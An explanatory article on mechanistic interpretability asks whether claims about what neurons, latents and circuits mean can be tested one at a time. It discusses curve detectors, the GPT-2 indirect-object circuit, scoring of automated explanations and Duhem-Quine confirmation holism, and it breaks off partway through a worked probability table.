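# Can claims about what a neural network feature or circuit means be tested one at a time?

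## What does a claim about the meaning of a feature or circuit say?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by examining its internal parts. Their findings are often short statements about what a part means, for instance that one neuron detects curves or that one group of components copies names. A network's many parts act together on every input, so it is an open question whether anyone can test or correct such a statement without also committing to a theory of the rest of the network.

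### Neurons, features and circuits

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a series of layers, each made up of many small units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a number, called its activation on that input. In many networks a neuron outputs zero whenever its sum is negative, and researchers say that it "fires" when the sum is positive. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them over a very large number of examples until the outputs are good enough. The people who build a network therefore have to find out after training what a given neuron responds to.

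A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. If the activations in the layer are a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, a direction assigns to each input the number w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ, where the weights w₁, …, wₙ are the same for all inputs. A single neuron is the simplest case, with one weight equal to 1 and the others equal to 0. A feature is a property of the input that, according to a researcher, the network represents, usually as a direction. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use "feature" sometimes for the internal component and sometimes for the property. It recommends two terms from philosophy, "vehicle" for the neuron or direction and "content" for the property it stands for, so a claim about meaning pairs a vehicle with a content.

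A much-studied claim of this kind concerns InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers introduced in 2014. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, reported that a family of neurons in one of its early layers, mixed3b, responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each neuron responds most strongly to curves at one orientation, and less as the curve turns away from it. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, count ten such neurons and examine one, 3b:379, most closely. The network learned to detect curves although it was trained only to sort photographs into categories.

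A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular task. In *Zoom In*, the components are features and the connections are the weights between them. For example, the curve detectors in layer mixed3b receive input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. The weights from simpler detectors to a later detector of similar orientation are positive along an arc, and the weights from those of the opposite orientation are negative along the same arc. The later detector therefore responds most when short pieces of curve line up.

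The standard example in a language model is coarser. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019 that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) of a text. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object of the sentence. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) also uses the task and gives the model's accuracy as roughly 80 per cent, on a different measure from the comparison of two names.

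This circuit is made up of attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, and the circuit contains 26 of them, in seven classes. Three of the classes correspond to the steps of a simple procedure: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Duplicate token heads signal that "John" has already appeared. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject of the sentence) pass this signal on, which steers the name mover heads away from "John". The name mover heads then copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output. Of the other four classes, two supply the duplication signal by a different route, one lowers the score of the right answer, and one takes over the copying if the name movers are missing.

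Claims about circuits rest largely on two kinds of intervention. One is ablation, in which the researcher replaces a component's activation with zero, with an average, or with its value on another input, to see what changes. Wang and colleagues found that replacing activations with zero gave noisy results, possibly because later components rely on the usual level of an activation. They used averages over sentences with three unrelated names, which removed the information about which name was repeated but kept the grammar. When they ablated every attention head outside the circuit in this way, the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names was 87 per cent of its original size. This is the circuit's faithfulness, the degree to which it reproduces the network's behaviour by itself. However, they left the network's other components untouched, including the layers of ordinary neurons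 between the attention layers, so the circuit was not working entirely by itself.

In activation patching, the researcher copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another and measures the effect. *PatchLens* (2026) uses a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If copying an activation from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run moves the model towards "Paris", that activation carried information that distinguishes the two sentences. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain why this is more selective than ablation. An activation may carry information about the sentence's language, that it concerns a location, and which landmark it names. Ablation disturbs all of these, whereas patching between these two sentences changes only the landmark. Patching from an Italian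 version of the Colosseum sentence into the English one would locate the language information instead. The result holds only for the kind of sentences tested.

### The proposal in *Zoom In*

Two years before the work on GPT-2, Olah and colleagues argued that the field should build on claims of about this size. They said that interpretability had no shared standards, with some researchers wanting benchmarks and others wanting studies of whether explanations help users. They preferred the standard of natural science, in which researchers would study a network as a biologist studies an organism and make statements about it that observation could refute. But a whole network is so large that it is very hard to make a robustly true statement about its behaviour, and hard even to work out which statements would be worth making.

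They got around the obstacle by making claims about very small subgraphs, each consisting of a handful of features and the weights between them. They argued that such claims are falsifiable because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when its weights change. For instance, if the account of the curve circuit is right, deleting the positive weights from the simpler curve detectors should weaken the later neuron's response to curves. If the circuit is small enough, one can derive the prediction mathematically.

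Olah and colleagues acknowledge that this rigour comes with narrow scope. A correct account of ten neurons in mixed3b does not explain why InceptionV1 labels a particular photograph as a particular breed of dog. They hoped that larger statements could be broken down into statements about circuits, so that circuits could serve as an "epistemic foundation" for interpretability. They were more tentative about this than about falsifiability ("perhaps", "with sufficient effort"), and they had no worked example of a whole network. Statements about circuits can provide this foundation only if someone can establish that they are true before an account of the whole network is available.

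### Input, use and exclusivity

"This neuron detects curves" is shorthand for several claims that do not all need the same evidence. Cammarata and colleagues suspected that some disputes over whether neurons detect anything arise because people have different claims in mind. They distinguished four: that the neurons fire because of curves, not something that tends to accompany curves; that they respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures; that they have no meaningful second function; and that the ten neurons together cover all orientations. The last claim is about the neurons as a group and could be false even if the description of each neuron were right.

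The statements that curves cause the neuron to fire and that it responds to a variety of curves are part of the input claim, which is a claim about what makes a unit active. Getting this claim right takes some work even for a neuron that seems simple. Many of the photographs that activate 3b:379 most strongly show clocks, so a researcher who looked only at those photographs could mistake it for a clock detector. Drawings of bare curves help rule this out, because some of them raise its activation to 24 standard deviations above average.

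A use claim is about what later parts of the network do with the activation. For the curve detectors, Olah and colleagues point to neurons in later layers that use them to detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) recommend describing both what causes a component to activate and what effects its activation has, and insist that any such description is a hypothesis until it has been validated. Some philosophers make use part of the definition of representation. Harding (2023), whose criteria *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses, holds that activations represent a property only if the system uses the information they carry about it.

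The input claim can be true of a unit while the obvious use claim is false. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a language model unit that is active mainly on text about business and financial competition. When they artificially raised its activation, the model wrote about war. Together, the two findings suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would have suggested alone. Across four language models, they found that descriptions based on a unit's inputs were generally better than descriptions based on its effects at predicting what activates the unit, but worse at predicting what it does to the model's text. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) similarly found that units that scored well on the input side were relatively ineffective at pushing a model's text towards a topic.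 However, both studies measure use by the model's final output. The units that a curve detector feeds into are in the middle of the network, and a unit could have a large effect on such units without producing an obvious theme in the final output.

An exclusivity claim is that a unit responds to nothing else, or that nothing else performs its function. It is much stronger than the input claim, since it covers every possible input or every other component, and a single exception refutes it. Olah and colleagues qualified it for the curve detectors, allowing that some other rare stimulus might also make them fire. The difficulty lies in the weak activations. The curve detector 3b:379 fires in 11 per cent of cases, mostly weakly, and when Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, many that made it fire seemed to contain no curve. Weighted by how strongly the neuron fired, curves and imperfect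 curves made up 55 per cent of its activation. On closer inspection, many of the remaining images contained faint curves, and Cammarata and colleagues attributed the rest to labelling errors or to misfiring on noisy images.

Harding also requires that a representation be capable of misrepresenting, though *Representation in large language models* disputes that this should be a criterion. Whether 3b:379 misfires when it responds to a noisy patch depends on what it means. The activation is an error if the feature means "curve", but correct if it means "curve or noisy patch". Counting activations does not show which meaning is right, so a researcher who calls the exceptions errors has already assumed part of what the exclusivity claim asserts.

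Testing the other half of the claim, that nothing else does the job, requires looking at the rest of the network. InceptionV1 has curve-detecting neurons in four consecutive layers. The ten curve detectors in mixed3b leave gaps in the range of orientations, and neurons that respond to two different orientations help fill them. Gorton (2024) found more curve detectors in the gaps by looking at combinations of neurons instead of single ones. These findings are all consistent with the statement that curves make 3b:379 fire.

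### Three senses of "individually"

The question of whether claims like these can be judged individually may be about testing, revision, or meaning. The question about testing is whether a researcher can examine one claim while taking others for granted. Comparing 3b:379 with hand-sorted images at first meant assuming that the labels were right. Most experiments in any science rely on such assumptions, which is harmless as long as the researcher has reasons for them that do not depend on the claim being tested.

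When a claim turns out to be wrong, other claims sometimes have to change with it. If 3b:379 had turned out to be a clock detector, the account of the units that use its output would also have needed rewriting, because a spiral detector that uses clock detectors is not the mechanism that Olah and colleagues described. Other corrections affect only part of an account. In the GPT-2 circuit, Wang and colleagues found induction heads, a type already known from earlier work, which help a model continue a sequence it has seen before. In the indirect-object task, their output marks the position of the repeated name. This finding changed the account of how later components use the heads' output, but not the account of what the heads respond to.

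A unit's meaning may also depend on other units. Williams and colleagues list several things that might determine the content of an internal representation: its relation to inputs, to the system's behaviour, to training examples, or to other representations. If relations to other representations determine content, a neuron that fired at exactly the same curves in a different network might not mean the same thing, because different units would use its output. Williams and colleagues also doubt that there is one correct way to divide a network into parts. If there isn't, which units could have meanings depends partly on what the researcher wants to explain.

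A thing's meaning may depend on a larger system even when a claim about that meaning can be tested alone, and the reverse may also be true. A chess piece is a bishop only because of the rules of the whole game, but a player can check whether it is a bishop without checking where all the other pieces are. The height of a mercury column may indicate temperature regardless of what other instruments exist, but checking the thermometer requires trusting a second one.

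## How is a claim about a single feature tested?

### Seven arguments for curve detectors

Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments for the claim that certain neurons in layer mixed3b detect curves. They proposed these arguments, none of which is specific to curves, as a general toolkit for testing what a unit responds to. Some require looking only at the neuron and its inputs, while others rely on assumptions about what neighbouring neurons do.

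The simplest test is feature visualisation. A program alters an image in small steps so that the neuron fires more and more strongly, and for the curve detectors the result is reliably a picture of curves. Everything in the picture is there because it raised the activation, so the test establishes a causal link. The next test uses photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Photographs that make a detector fire strongly contain curves at the expected orientation, and those that make it fire moderately tend to contain imperfect curves or curves slightly off that orientation. Photographs can also reveal a second kind of stimulus that an optimised picture would not show. Because photographs contain much besides curves, Olah and colleagues also generated artificial curves with different orientations, curvatures and backgrounds. The detectors fired only at curves near their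 own orientation, and did not fire strongly at straight lines or sharp corners. A researcher could run all of these tests without assuming anything about what other neurons in InceptionV1 detect.

Joint tuning compares a neuron's responses with those of the other neurons in its family. Olah and colleagues took photographs that made one detector fire and rotated them. As the photographs turned, that detector's activation gradually fell and the detector for the next orientation began to fire. Together, the family covered the full 360 degrees. The fall in the first neuron's activation is evidence about that neuron alone, but the conclusion that the neurons detect rotated versions of the same thing also depends on having identified the other neurons correctly.

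The remaining three arguments, which Olah and colleagues call circuit-based, depend more heavily on other units. First, they inferred how the neuron detects curves from its incoming weights. A positive weight from an earlier neuron supports the claim only if that earlier neuron detects lines or simple curves. The same weight from a neuron that responds to fur would suggest something else. Second, they cited the later neurons that use the detectors' output, which assumes that those neurons detect circles and spirals. Finally, they set all the weights of a curve-detecting circuit by hand, following their account of how it works, and the handmade neurons behaved much like the originals. This is a demanding test, because a badly mistaken account would be unlikely to produce a working copy. However, it tests the account of the whole circuit at once, so a failure would not have shown which part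 was wrong.

The tests that involve a single neuron are easy to run for curves, because anyone can draw a curve. They are harder to run for a neuron in a later layer of InceptionV1 that responds to dogs' heads from any angle, because making artificial examples would require a three-dimensional model of a dog. Olah and colleagues note that the circuit-based arguments remain easy to apply to such neurons. So the more abstract the feature, the more its evidence is likely to come from interpretations of other units.

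Even together, the seven arguments do not settle the exclusivity claim. Nothing in the weights suggested a second cause of firing, but Olah and colleagues concede that they do not understand the role of many smaller weights.

### Precision, recall and causal effect

If a claim takes the form of a written label, a researcher can score it by counting. The label is treated as a prediction that the unit will be active on inputs that fit it and inactive on all others. Suppose a researcher labels a unit "Arabic script" and checks it on 1,000 tokens, with these invented results:

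| | Unit active | Unit inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token in Arabic script | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Any other token | 10 | 930 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The label's precision is the share of tokens fitting the label on which the unit is active, 40/60 or 0.67. Its recall is the share of the unit's active tokens that fit the label, 40/50 or 0.80. Low precision means the label is too broad. Low recall means the unit also responds to something the label leaves out, which counts against an exclusivity claim. (Researchers who treat the unit as the predictor and the label as the truth swap the two names.) The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.73, and is high only when both are high. Simple accuracy would be misleading, because the label is correct on 970 of the 1,000 tokens, but a label that fitted no tokens would still be correct on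 950.

To test the use claim, a researcher has to measure the unit's causal effect by changing its activation and recording how the model's output changes. Precision and recall are not evidence for or against this claim.

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, made all of these measurements on a real unit that responds to Arabic script. The unit was one of 4,096 latents in a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations using only a few latents at a time. The activations came from a very small language model with only one layer.

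To test the label "Arabic script", the researchers needed a way to recognise the script without using the network. Arabic script has its own blocks in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, so they could calculate how much more likely a piece of text was to occur in Arabic script than in the training data as a whole. By this measure, Arabic script made up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the latent was active. The share rose from 25 per cent where the latent was barely active to 98 per cent where its activation exceeded 5. The label therefore had a recall of 0.81 overall and close to 1 for strong activations.

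The latent also missed some Arabic text. It failed to fire on several examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and when the model received a single letter as two tokens, the latent typically fired only on the second. Other latents fired on the tokens it missed. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the latent's activation and the presence of Arabic script was 0.74. The researchers could measure these gaps by studying this latent alone, but they needed the other latents to explain the gaps as the result of several latents splitting Arabic text between them.

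They then tested the latent's causal effect. When they set its activation to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters and better at predicting a full stop. When they held it at its maximum while the model continued a list of numbers, the text changed as the label would suggest. These results are separate evidence because the autoencoder was trained only on the layer's activations, not on their effect on the output.

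The researchers also checked that they had not just rediscovered a neuron. The neuron with the most similar activations responded to a mixture of non-English languages. In a second model, trained on the same data from a different random starting point, they found a latent whose activations had a 0.91 correlation with those of the original latent. They acknowledged that they had picked an easy case. A computer can apply the definition of a script, but a latent for text about fantasy games would be hard to check this way.

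### GPT-4's explanations of neurons

In the same year, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 write explanations for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small. They scored each explanation by a method called simulation, in which GPT-4 used the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of sample texts, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of these explanations, chosen at random from the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8.

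The researchers built two sets of sentences for each explanation. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and put each into a sentence. To measure recall, they searched a large collection of text for passages that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fitted the explanation. They checked the sentences by hand and found more than 95 per cent valid. On average, precision was 0.64, recall was 0.50 and the F1 score was 0.56. One neuron, explained as "days of the week", fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. Across the 300 neurons tested, higher scores from GPT-4 did not go with higher F1 scores (the correlation was −0.1).

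Huang and colleagues describe how a poor explanation can score so well. The simulation score came from ten texts, five on which the neuron was most active and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". In a test with equal numbers of both years, the explanation would have a precision of 0.50. But the five most activating texts all contain "2000", so the error can show up only if "2001" appears in one of the five random texts. If a fraction p of all texts contain "2001", the chance of this is 1 − (1 − p)⁵. If p is one in a thousand, the test would miss the error 99.5 per cent of the time.

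They also tested causal effect by activation patching. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model continues with "2024". If a neuron carries the year, then giving it the activation it has on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001". They set up similar tasks for numbers, verbs, expressions of time and places, and patched larger and larger shares of the neurons in a layer. On most tasks, choosing the neurons by GPT-4's explanations worked about as well as choosing them at random, though it did better than chance on numbers. Choosing the neurons whose activations correlated most closely with the relevant words worked far better on all the tasks.

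The precision and recall results are direct evidence against many of the explanations as input claims. The patching results are harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the model's answer, even for neurons that tracked the concept well. Single neurons may be too small a unit to visibly affect the output, in which case the test provides little evidence about whether a given explanation is right.

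### How researchers score explanations now

By 2025, researchers had moved most of this work from neurons to the latents of sparse autoencoders, and had added tests that need less compute than simulation. In detection, a language model reads an explanation of a latent and a set of texts, then must pick out the texts that contain a token on which the latent is active. In fuzzing, researchers mark some of the tokens in each text, and the model must judge whether the marked tokens fit the explanation.

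Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that a simple rule can do well on such a test without using the explanation. Chen examined 1,001 fuzzing test results for 500 latents of GPT-2 small, taken from Neuronpedia, a public directory of latents. The texts on which a latent was active were 17 tokens long and cut so that the strongest activation usually fell on the middle token. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked was right 97.9 per cent of the time, averaged over active and inactive texts, compared with 83.8 per cent for the language models that used the explanations.

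Neuronpedia does not record which tokens were marked, so Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the software. With the marks in the inactive texts placed at random, the rule scored 88.0 per cent, and its advantage over the language models was no longer statistically significant. A different rule, which only counted the marks and so did not depend on their position, scored 96.9 per cent. There is little sign that the language models relied on position, since they rarely followed it in the few cases where it pointed to the wrong answer. Even so, a high score on such a test is weak evidence that an explanation is accurate. Chen found better evidence using ordinary text cut at random points, where a commercial model's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it received the right explanations, and 0.013 when it received explanations of other latents.

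Explanations of rare features are hard to test on random text. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a latent that responds to mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, and is active on about one token in 10,000. A random sample will probably contain neither, so an explanation that mentions only Socrates would pass without having been tested. They also warn against relying on the average score of an autoencoder's latents. Across hundreds of autoencoders, the latents that contributed most to the total activation were less interpretable than the rest.

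Researchers can test a rare feature by writing new text for it. *SAGE* (2025) has a language model write sentences from the explanation alone, and counts a sentence as a success if the latent's activation exceeds half the maximum seen in the original examples. The success rate estimates the explanation's precision, with a stricter standard for what counts as active. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes two explanations on Neuronpedia that failed a test of this kind. According to the first, a latent responded to instructions for web development, but text written from that explanation did not activate it, and the latent turned out to respond to the programming language Dart. The second explanation was "third-person singular verbs", but the latent responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. These cases were chosen to show the advantages of the paper's method, so they do not indicate how common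 such errors are.

### Other data and random comparisons

Even an explanation with high precision and recall may hold only for the kind of text researchers tested it on. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that translates from English into Spanish, and a neuron that makes it choose the masculine form. If every doctor in the test data is male and every man is a doctor, "doctor" and "male" fit the neuron's activations equally well. The model is biased if the neuron responds to "doctor", but may only be reporting the person's gender if it responds to "male". More data of the same kind would not separate the two explanations, so a researcher would need sentences about female doctors or about men with other jobs.

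Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, ran such a test on Serbian, which uses both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet. A program can convert one to the other without loss, so a sentence can be tested in both alphabets with the same wording and meaning. Karne selected latents from Gemma 3, a Google language model, that had labels describing a meaning and were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. These latents failed to fire on the Serbian translation up to four times as often as on an English paraphrase, and on the Cyrillic version up to 1.35 times as often as on the Latin one. Selecting latents that responded to English and Russian exaggerates the gap between those languages and Serbian, but it does not explain the difference between the Serbian alphabets, because it favoured neither.

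Tests of a label also need a comparison with random units. When Huang and colleagues paired their 300 explanations with randomly chosen neurons, the average F1 score was zero, so a score of 0.56 was clearly better than chance. But when they fitted a weighted combination of neurons to each explanation, 16 neurons with similar explanations scored 0.73 and 16 random neurons scored 0.69. Without the random group, 0.73 would have looked like good evidence that those particular neurons represented the concept.

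Another control is to repeat the whole analysis on a network that has learned nothing. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) gave BERT, a language model, random weights and passed 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Several patterns in its activations were significantly correlated with whether a review was positive or negative, and a simple classifier could predict this from the activations with some success. The paper's title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. Because the standard analysis of the time did not correct for the large number of comparisons, it found activity that appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs.

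Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did the same for sparse autoencoders. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. They trained autoencoders on the original and random models, had a language model explain 100 latents from each autoencoder, and scored the explanations by fuzzing. In many settings, especially with larger models, the scores for the random networks were close to those for the trained ones. In another version, the researchers replaced each token with fresh random numbers every time it appeared, and the scores fell to near chance.

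Many of the explanations for the random networks may still have been true. The latents in these networks tended to respond to one token or a few, and a network with random weights still passes on information about which token it has received. "Active on the word 'nature'" can therefore be an accurate input claim about such a network. The result undermines the inference that an explanation with a high score describes something the network learned. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, and Heap and colleagues found no such trend in the random ones. The contrast between trained and random networks may also be sharper in small models. When the Anthropic researchers shuffled the weights of their one-layer model, they found latents for single words and others they could not sensibly interpret.

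Méloux and colleagues propose that researchers treat the random network as a null hypothesis and report a finding only if it is stronger in the trained network. They call this "a very low bar". The test rules out explanations that any network of the same design would yield, but it cannot distinguish between two explanations that both depend on training, such as "doctor" and "male".

### Which evidence supports which claim

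Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many interpretability papers use one kind of evidence to support a claim that needs another. They sort evidence with the "causal ladder" of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which has separate rungs for observing a system, for intervening on it, and for working out what would have happened in a particular case. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the next. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests but can be "jailbroken", or tricked into complying:

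| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Observation: activations in a layer differ between refused and accepted requests | Refusal can be predicted from this layer | The layer computes refusal |
| Intervention: changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Changes here affect refusal under the conditions tested | This is the refusal mechanism, or it will work against new jailbreaks |
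| Counterfactual: a particular change would have made the model refuse a request it accepted | The change would have worked for that request | The same change would work for other requests |

By this standard, correctly predicting when a latent is active is observational evidence for an explanation. Joshi and colleagues accept such evidence as showing that the explanation distinguishes activating text from other text, but not as confirming the latent's causal role. Fuzzing, detection and simulation all produce this kind of evidence, however high the score. Ablation and patching are interventions, so they support claims about how a particular change affects the network on the inputs tested.

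What the researcher changes also matters. Drawing an artificial curve changes the neuron's input, so it can show that curves cause the neuron to fire, which photographs alone cannot. To show that the neuron's firing causes anything later in the network, a researcher has to change the neuron's own activation, as the Anthropic researchers did with the Arabic-script latent.

Neither kind of intervention is enough to show that a latent is the only one with a particular effect. Changing the Arabic-script latent showed that it affects the model's predictions of Arabic text, but did not rule out other latents that do the same. The Anthropic researchers found at least three others in the same autoencoder that respond to Arabic and related scripts.

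## Why might no such claim be testable on its own?

Suppose the Anthropic researchers had held their Arabic-script latent at its maximum and the model's text had not changed. The latent might have had no effect on the output, or the researchers might have used a text in which Arabic was too unlikely to appear. According to an old argument in the philosophy of science, every failed prediction leaves a choice between explanations like these, so no experiment can refute one hypothesis in isolation. The view that evidence bears on groups of hypotheses, and not on one alone, is called confirmation holism.

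### Duhem and Quine

At the start of the twentieth century, the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that a hypothesis in physics cannot be tested on its own. A hypothesis H yields a prediction O only together with auxiliary assumptions A about the instruments, the conditions of the experiment and other theories. If O does not occur, at least one of H and A is false, but not necessarily H.

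One of Pierre Duhem's examples comes from optics. Franz Neumann had assumed that the vibrations in polarised light run parallel to a certain plane. Otto Wiener worked out that, if so, two beams meeting at a particular angle should produce alternating light and dark bands. The bands did not appear, and Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that the intensity of light depends on the average kinetic energy of the vibrations. Henri Poincaré showed that Neumann's hypothesis was consistent with Wiener's photographs if intensity depended on average potential energy instead.

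Duhem also denied that refuting one theory can establish its rival. When Léon Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water than in air, many physicists took this as proof that light is a wave in an ether, since Newton's theory of light as a stream of projectiles implied the opposite. Duhem replied that physicists can never be sure they have thought of every possibility, and pointed out that James Clerk Maxwell had since described light as an electrical disturbance. (Rival circuits that fit the same results raise a similar problem.)

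Duhem thought that the difficulty of testing a claim on its own affected some sciences less than physics. A physiologist who believes that the front root of a spinal nerve controls movement can cut it and see whether part of the body stops moving but keeps its sensation. This experiment is an ablation, so interpretability might be less affected too, except where its instruments depend on further assumptions. Duhem noted the same exception in physiology, where anyone who uses a thermometer relies on the physics behind it. An interpretability researcher can read a neuron's activation directly and exactly, but studying a latent requires a sparse autoencoder, and so the assumption that its latents correspond to something in the network.

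Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who must locate an illness from its effects on the whole patient, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take a watch apart and examine each wheel. His comparison was about testing hypotheses, and a hypothesis about a network component may be hard to test even when the component is easy to remove. Interpretability researchers can inspect every weight, remove any component and run the network again on exactly the same input, but what the removal shows about the component depends on what the remaining components do without it.

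The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), extended the argument to all knowledge, including mathematics and logic. He held that statements about the world are tested against experience "only as a corporate body", and that anyone can hold on to any statement by changing enough of the others. But he did not think that every revision was equally natural. Someone whose experience conflicted with the belief that there are brick houses on Elm Street would normally give up that belief and perhaps a few related ones, because people tend to disturb the rest of their beliefs as little as possible. He contrasted such statements with the highly theoretical ones of physics or logic, which have no close connection to any particular experience. "This neuron fires at curves" seems closer to the statement about houses. Even if Quine is right about the logic, it is still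 unclear how many other claims a researcher would have to reconsider in practice.

### One failed ablation

Suppose a researcher claims that a direction in the middle of a language model represents whether the subject of a sentence is plural, and that later layers use it to choose between "is" and "are". Given "The keys on the table", the model continues with "are". The researcher ablates the direction by replacing its activation with the average over many sentences. They expect the model to choose the wrong verb more often, but it still chooses correctly.

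The claim may be false, but the prediction also depended on at least four auxiliary assumptions. One is that the researcher ablated the right direction. Researchers often find a direction by training a classifier on activations to distinguish two kinds of sentence. The classifier's direction may only approximate the one that later layers use, in which case ablating it would leave part of the signal in place.

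The researcher also assumed that the activations after the ablation were normal. On real sentences, the network may never produce the average value alongside the layer's other activations, and later layers may react to the combination in ways that have nothing to do with plurals. The average may also contain information. If most of the sentences used to compute it had plural subjects, it would itself indicate a plural, and the model would keep choosing "are".

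The prediction also depended on no other component compensating, as some attention heads in GPT-2 small do when the name movers are missing. Finally, the data and the metric had to be able to reveal an effect. In "The two keys on the table", the word "two" gives the model another way to find the right verb. If the researcher counted only changes in the model's first choice, they would have missed a fall in the probability of "are" from 0.95 to 0.60.

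The failed prediction shows only that at least one of H and these four assumptions (A₁ to A₄) is false. A successful prediction would have raised a similar difficulty, because the ablation might have made the model choose the wrong verb by disrupting its processing in general.

The researcher can always blame a failed test on an auxiliary assumption without contradiction. Compensation, in which another component takes over for the one that was disabled, is an especially convenient excuse because it can explain the absence of any effect. But it is also a claim about the network, so the researcher can look for the component that took over. If a thorough search doesn't find one, the excuse becomes less believable.

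### Finding the mistaken assumption

Duhem thought that when a prediction fails, scientists use "good sense" to decide which assumption to reject. Logic alone does not settle this judgement, and reasonable people may disagree about it for a while. Jean-Baptiste Biot defended the projectile theory of light for years by adding one correction after another. He gave up after Foucault's experiment, although he could logically have continued. Later philosophers tried to describe more exactly how scientists make these decisions.

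In 1980, Clark Glymour argued that scientists can test one hypothesis in a theory by using other parts of the theory to calculate quantities they cannot measure directly. He called this bootstrapping. The calculation counts as a test only if the measurements could have led to values that contradict the hypothesis. Since different tests use different parts of the theory, scientists can use the pattern of successes and failures to find which part is wrong.

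For example, suppose a researcher's account of plurals has three parts: a direction carries the signal, an attention head moves the signal to the verb's position, and a later neuron responds to it by making "are" more likely. The researcher could measure the direction's activation, calculate what the head should pass on, and compare this with what it does pass on. They could also add the signal directly at the verb's position and see whether the neuron responds. If the first test fails and the second succeeds, the claim about the head is probably wrong, because both tests relied on the claim about the direction and the second test's success supports that claim. This approach needs a fairly detailed account of the mechanism, however. A researcher who has only a label for one latent has no other parts to base such calculations on.

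Deborah Mayo, who developed her account in the 1990s, is more concerned with the particular ways an experiment can mislead. On her view, a claim has passed a severe test only if it would very probably have failed that test had it been false. The test in Huang and colleagues' example of the years 2000 and 2001 has almost no severity, because five random texts would hardly ever have exposed the mistake. Mayo also argues that scientists can break an inquiry into small questions about possible errors and check for each error separately, so they do not have to test a whole body of theory at once.

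The researcher studying plurals could check the data and metric by copying the layer's entire activation, at every position, from a run on "The key on the table" into the run on "The keys on the table". The model should switch to "is". If it still appears to choose "are", something is wrong with the experiment, and ablating a single direction could not have been informative. To check whether the ablation disrupts the network as a whole, the researcher could change random directions by the same amount and see whether the model's predictions get worse. Neither check assumes that the direction represents plurals. Compensation is harder to rule out with a check like these, because any later component might take over.

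In 1979, Jon Dorling showed how to divide the blame using probabilities. His example was a conflict between the moon's observed motion and the motion astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory. They had assumed that tidal friction and other influences on the earth's rotation were too small to matter. Using probabilities he considered realistic for the time, Dorling found that the conflict should hardly have reduced anyone's confidence in Newton's theory, because most of the blame fell on the assumption about the earth.

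### Working out the probabilities

The same method works for the failed ablation, here with invented numbers. Let H be the claim about plurals, and let A be the statement that all four auxiliaries are true. Suppose H and A are independent, so learning whether one is true would not change the probability of the other. Before the experiment, the researcher gives H a probability of 0.70 and A a probability of 0.90. If both are true, the chance of a failed result is only 0.01. If the auxiliaries are true but H is false, the chance is 0.60. If any auxiliary is false, the experiment is a poor test of H, and the chance is 0.30 whether or not H is true.

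| Case | Probability beforehand | Chance of the failed result | Product |
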